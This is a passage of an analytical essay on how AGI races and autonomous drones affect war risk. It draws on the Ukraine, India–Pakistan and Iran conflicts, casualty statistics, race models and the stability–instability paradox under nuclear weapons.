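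*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Repeated sabotage also increases the risk of war. If each act had an independent 2% chance of starting a war, 20 acts would carry a 33% chance.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, advising the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled aggression whichever country leads and however fast the technology advances. A state that expects to survive its rival's lead has less to gain from attacking first.

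### Is a fast, open race safer?

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments must guess each other's progress and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period if governments could track it using published test results and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, arguing that speed pushes companies and countries to neglect safety and leaves little time to agree on rules.

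Openness can prevent an attack based on exaggerated fears. Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But openness does not make a rising state's promises believable. A government that can see it is about to fall far behind has more reason to attack than one that is unsure. Speed increases the danger because it leaves less time for concessions or catching up. Kreps's argument for openness is therefore stronger than her argument for speed.

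Openness also affects how carefully states develop the technology, because states that know the race is close are tempted to cut back on safety. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state's performance is its research capability minus what it puts into safety. The better performer is more likely to win, and how much the winner put into safety determines the chance that using the technology causes a disaster.

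Suppose two equally capable states each choose a level of safety that gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each values winning safely at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, so each has an expected value of 0.675. One state then considers lowering its safety to 80%. If a small lead hardly affects who wins, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%, and its expected value falls to 0.63. If a small lead matters a lot, its chance of winning rises to 73% and its expected value to 0.71, so it cuts safety, and its rival has the same reason to follow. A state that knows it is hopelessly behind gains almost nothing by cutting safety.

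This model leaves out the choice to attack, and adding it would complicate the advice. A large, visible gap discourages both states from cutting corners, but it also gives the weaker one a reason for preventive war. A small gap removes much of that reason but makes cutting corners more tempting. Cutting corners is probably the greater danger between the United States and China, because nuclear retaliation makes a deliberate attack very risky. For rivals without nuclear weapons, a large gap could be more dangerous than a small one.

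## Would there be more wars, and what would they be like?

Theorists expect autonomous weapons to make wars more frequent, smaller, longer, less decisive and more often aimed at civilians. Some also expect fewer soldiers to die, because machines will take their place. The wars since 2022 are a first test of these predictions, although people still steer most of the drones used in them.

### More conflicts, but not necessarily because of drones

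The standard counts of armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most on record and up from two in 2023. The 65 conflicts that involved at least one government were also a record. Thirteen of them were wars, meaning that each killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. The table adds 2024 figures from Rustad (2026), *Conflict trends*, and Bartlett (2026), *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*.

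| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts between states | 4 | 8 |
| All conflicts involving a state | 61 | 65 |
| Deaths in all organised violence | 187,000 | 244,600 |
| Deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians | 14,200 | 76,500 |

Deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians rose by 62,300, more than the rise in total deaths, so deaths in fighting between armed opponents fell slightly. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces massacred tens of thousands of civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. Drones have made that war deadlier, but fighters on the ground carried out these massacres.

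The eight conflicts between states that Bartlett lists were Russia against Ukraine, India against Pakistan, Pakistan against Afghanistan, Thailand against Cambodia, Israel against Iran, Israel against Syria, Israel against Yemen, and the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis in the Red Sea. Israel took part in three of the eight and Pakistan in two, so one regional crisis can change such a small count considerably.

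The rise has plausible causes other than the spread of drones. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) attributes the return of conflict between states to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation, particularly in the Middle East. Thailand and Cambodia, for example, disputed their border long before either had drones. UCDP's researchers also point to the United States turning against the international order it built. But UCDP's Therese Pettersson told Bartlett, who had asked about the Trump administration, that the data could not establish a direct causal link to American policy, and that the trend began earlier. Claims that drones caused the rise call for the same caution.

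Wars can also start arms races, as the war in Ukraine did with drones. Most of the eight conflicts involve at least one state with armed drones, but such states also tend to have large armies and old enemies.

The most widely used conflict statistics could also miss many clashes if autonomous weapons make them more frequent and less deadly. UCDP records a conflict only if fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, so two navies could destroy hundreds of each other's drones without appearing in the data, as long as nobody died.

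### How autonomous is the war in Ukraine?

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best available test, because both sides use enormous numbers of drones and are making them more autonomous. CSIS's mid-2026 study *Russian Blood and Treasure* describes the Hornet, one of the more advanced Ukrainian models. It costs about $6,000, flies up to 150 km and can attack only once. Its software searches live video for targets, recognises decoys by their shape, surface texture and heat, and guides the final dive. CSIS calls it autonomous, though a drone with these abilities could still require a person to approve the target.

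Russia has similar technology. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since autonomous guidance may only mean navigating without satellites. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts warn Russia is using its recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use.

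In most crews, a pilot still flies the drone with help from software. A Ukrainian quoted by Martyshchenko describes AI that spots a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and marks it with a square on the screen. In September, the news agency UNN reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, "Without GPS or constant contact", 2026). So the war is mainly evidence of what happens when both sides have millions of cheap piloted drones with increasingly capable software.

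### Machines that kill soldiers

Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front, but estimates of their share vary. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to them (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). CSIS cites estimates that they cause over 90% of Russian casualties. According to Ukrainian figures for September 2026, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded, or 71% (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

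These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a strike may hurt nobody. They also depend on which casualty total is right. Ukraine's defence ministry says drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russians between January and late October, or about 30,000 a month. CSIS puts Russian casualties from all causes at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, so if both were right, drones would account for nearly all of them. Ukrainian units also exchange points for equipment, and they earn those points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to claim as many as possible, though the ministry says it verifies each hit on video.

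The war between Russia and Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers even though both armies are heavily automated, contrary to the hope that automation would spare soldiers. CSIS estimates that by June 2026 Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 450,000 deaths, and Ukraine had suffered 525,000 to 625,000, including 125,000 to 150,000 deaths. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives a higher estimate of Russian deaths, based on records that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency. Meduza and another independent outlet, Mediazona, checked the records against other sources and judged them genuine. They estimate 490,000 registered deaths by the end of September, and more than 700,000 with the missing included.

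Gartzke described a war with few casualties, assuming that both sides would send machines instead of people. But Russia still sends small groups of soldiers on foot into the strip along the front that drones watch and attack, which CSIS estimates is 20 to 40 km wide. Ukraine usually keeps its infantry out of this zone, and machines increasingly hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’*.

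The side that replaces soldiers with machines seems to lose fewer soldiers. According to CSIS, Russia suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian one during much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, in large part because of Ukrainian drones. CSIS also blames poor Russian training and tactics, and says that SpaceX's decision to limit Russian access to its Starlink satellite service probably made Russian command problems worse. An army that keeps attacking prepared defences would also lose more people than the defenders even without drones.

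Replacing soldiers with drones also makes the pilots more valuable targets. Russia's Rubikon drone warfare unit has been effective at hitting Ukrainian drone operators and cutting supply lines. This fits Gartzke's argument that an enemy who gains little by destroying machines will look for the people behind them.

Russia's losses in Ukraine cast some doubt on the argument that autonomous weapons would make war more likely by reducing the casualties that governments fear. The Russian government has kept fighting for years despite more deaths than any major power has suffered in a war since 1945. But it seems to have expected a quick victory in 2022, so its persistence doesn't show that it would have invaded if it had known how many soldiers it would lose.

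### A slow front and a wide war

The predictions that wars would be long and indecisive fit Ukraine much better. By December 2026 the war had lasted longer than the First World War. In the most prominent recent offensives, Russian forces advanced 50 to 90 metres a day, compared with 3,000 to more than 7,000 metres a day in the opening phase of the invasion. They took almost two years to advance the 50 km to Pokrovsk and capture it.

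Recent monthly changes in territory in Ukraine are so small that observers disagree about who gained ground. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front, judged that Russia lost more territory than it consolidated in October 2026, for the second month in a row (Cole 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres in November (Smart and Pfarrer 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*), but Kostenko (2026) reports a net Russian loss for the same month in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ("Ukraine's forces managed to retake 88 km² in November").

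Russia holds roughly 118,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, so either change is tiny by comparison. Ukraine's General Staff puts Russian casualties in November at 68,104. If that figure and ISW's are both right, Russia suffered about 3,400 casualties for each square kilometre it gained.

Drones are one reason for the stalemate. Because of them, Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. But minefields, fortifications and artillery also matter, and the front had already slowed in 2023, before drone production reached its present scale. CSIS compares the current pace of advance to that of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, when no army had attack drones. Wars between states also often end indecisively. According to CSIS, only 21% of those since the Second World War ended in a battlefield victory for one side.

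The front has hardly moved, but the war has spread far behind it. CSIS collected data on more than 20,000 incidents involving Ukrainian strikes on Russian targets, including oil refineries, drone and missile factories, microelectronics plants, railways and bases. The most distant target was more than 6,000 km from Kyiv. These drone and missile attacks reduced Russia's refining capacity and caused petrol shortages in some areas, but they have not crippled its ability to fight.

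Gartzke predicted attacks on factories, but he expected them to begin after one side had lost its machines. In Ukraine, the drone fighting and the attacks on factories are happening at the same time, because neither side can destroy drones faster than the other replaces them. The strikes have not made the Russian government concede, which supports Gartzke's doubt that destroying equipment and industry is enough to settle a major dispute.

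### Civilians

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified 2,514 civilian deaths and 12,142 injuries in 2025, 31% more casualties than the year before (*2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022*, 2026). Short-range drones killed 577 people and injured 3,288, an increase of 120%. The mission's head, Danielle Bell, said the drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", partly because ambulances and evacuation teams could no longer work there safely.

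The first ten months of 2026 were worse, with 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured. The table gives October's figures from the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026*. The last row is the remainder.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
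| Glide bombs dropped by aircraft | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

Short-range drones caused 448 civilian casualties that month, compared with an average of 322 a month in 2025. Their share of casualties fell from 26% to 19% because casualties from other weapons rose faster. The total for all drones is higher, but the mission counts long-range drones together with missiles. On 2 November, in one of the deadliest attacks of the war, bombs rather than drones or missiles hit a school and its shelter in Komyshuvakha, where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, according to the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*.

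We can learn little about autonomous weapons from most of this harm. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — December 2025* notes that the short-range drones that hit civilians are mainly first-person-view models, so a person was usually steering. Autonomous versions might kill fewer civilians if their software reliably recognised civilians, or more if it misidentified a farmer's van as an army truck and nobody was watching.

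The war in Ukraine only partly supports the prediction that machines would shift violence from soldiers to civilians. Attacks on civilians have increased, but so has the killing of soldiers. UCDP counted at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, and the UN mission verified civilian deaths equal to about 3% of that number. Both are minimum counts, and civilian deaths are harder to verify in occupied territory, but no plausible correction would make civilians the majority of the dead.

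Russia has also attacked power stations and other energy sites across Ukraine, causing rolling blackouts as the country enters its fifth winter of war. Ukraine has attacked electricity infrastructure in occupied territory. These attacks harm many more people than they kill, so casualty figures understate the pressure on civilians.

### Four days in May, and the war with Iran

Two states can use drones against each other and stop within days, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May, India attacked sites in Pakistan with missiles and crewed aircraft, and it later acknowledged losing some jets. Both countries then sent drones across the border. India claimed that Pakistan had used 300 to 400 of them in one night, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down dozens of Indian ones. A ceasefire on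 10 May ended the exchange. The two governments acknowledged dozens of deaths on their own sides.

The fighting between India and Pakistan looks much more like the frequent, small clashes in the predictions than the war in Ukraine does, although both conflicts involved some of the same kinds of weapon. The governments' aims probably explain the difference. Russia invaded to subjugate its neighbour, while neither India nor Pakistan tried to take and hold territory. India and Pakistan also both had nuclear weapons, and foreign governments pressed them to stop. The length of a war therefore seems to depend less on the type of weapon than on the aims of those fighting and their fear of escalation.

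It is harder to say whether drones made the crisis worse or better. They let each government respond without risking more pilots, which could have made it easier to keep fighting. They could also have satisfied demands for retaliation with less loss than further air raids or a ground attack. We can't tell which effect was stronger from a single crisis, with no comparable case without drones. The next crisis could draw in other countries more easily, because India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, according to Kempkey and colleagues.

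The United States and Iran were less evenly matched in their 2026 war, in which AI helped American forces strike thousands of targets. Iran fought back with missiles and one-way attack drones. CSIS groups the number of American deaths in this campaign, Operation Epic Fury, with the small numbers in the US invasions of Grenada and Panama.

A powerful state can still fight a war and lose few of its own soldiers, even when its opponent has many drones. This was already true in the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States lost 383 people and had air superiority but neither modern AI nor armed drones. Low American losses in 2026 may be due as much to aircraft, missiles and the lack of a large ground invasion as to software. Iran's drones did not deter the attack, though they gave Iran a way to hit back.

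### Small wars under nuclear weapons

The fighting between India and Pakistan is a standard example of the stability-instability paradox. This is the idea that two states that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons avoid all-out war, but feel freer to fight on a small scale because each expects the other to stop before the conflict becomes nuclear. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the theory in the 1960s, and the military writer B. H. Liddell Hart had made much the same point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954. Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons might bring a "spate of smaller wars".

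Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, follows the scholar Christopher Watterson in distinguishing two versions of the paradox. In the red-line version, fear of nuclear war limits how far a conflict can escalate. Both governments know roughly where that limit is, so small attacks below it are fairly safe. In the brinkmanship version, there is no such limit. Any clash carries some risk of getting out of control, and a government may deliberately accept this risk to frighten its rival into concessions.

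The two versions lead to very different conclusions about cheap machines. Suppose two nuclear powers have one small clash every ten years, and each clash has an independent 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war. Over a century, the chance of nuclear war is about 5%. If drones make clashes five times as frequent and the risk per clash stays the same, that chance rises to about 22%. The risk per clash would have to fall to 0.1% to cancel out the increase. In the red-line version, the risk per clash is already close to zero, so the extra clashes barely raise the chance of nuclear war.

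Johnson favours the brinkmanship version. He argues that AI makes a clash faster and more complex and reduces human control, so a government can't count on stopping at the level it intended. Snyder had already described how a limited war can undermine nuclear stability. A state that is losing, or that has suffered a small nuclear strike, may decide that waiting has become more dangerous than striking first. Fast weapons would leave it less time to check that judgement.

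Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional scenarios in which American and Chinese AI-enabled weapons turn a crisis over Taiwan into an unintended nuclear detonation. Johnson says they are not meant as predictions. They show how the steps could fit together but not how likely that outcome is, because a writer can make any chain of events lead to disaster.

The evidence for the paradox itself is limited too. Johnson notes that case studies rely heavily on India and Pakistan and on the Cold War superpowers, which scholars may choose because they fit the theory. He also cites an alternative explanation, that hostile neighbours both fight more and seek nuclear weapons. If so, the weapons may not cause the fighting.

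Recent wars fit the red-line version better so far. India and Pakistan stopped after four days. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has struck Ukrainka Air Base, home to Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But these are only a few cases, and in each of them people had days to reconsider. Johnson's argument is about conflicts in which they don't have that time.

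### A war between autonomous forces

No two states have yet fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons on both sides, so some of the most important predictions remain untested. Nobody knows whether a government would concede after losing its machines but few of its people. The war in Ukraine can't be used to test this, because both sides lose soldiers every day and each can see how much the other is willing to suffer. It is also unknown whether two automated forces would escalate before their governments could stop them. Ukraine is a poor test of this too, because both governments had already chosen to fight.

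It is also unclear how much harder such a war would be to end if a ceasefire order had to reach the machines. A small example is the temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, in southern Ukraine, in October, when the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, but mines continued to hurt people. Drone pilots can obey an order to stop, but an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link, like a mine, couldn't receive one.

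Better evidence on autonomy could come from Ukraine even before such a war. Its armed forces store video of each confirmed drone hit in Delta, a battle-management system. If they also noted whether a person or the software chose the target, researchers could track the growth of autonomy month by month and compare how often each kind of strike hits soldiers, civilians or nothing.
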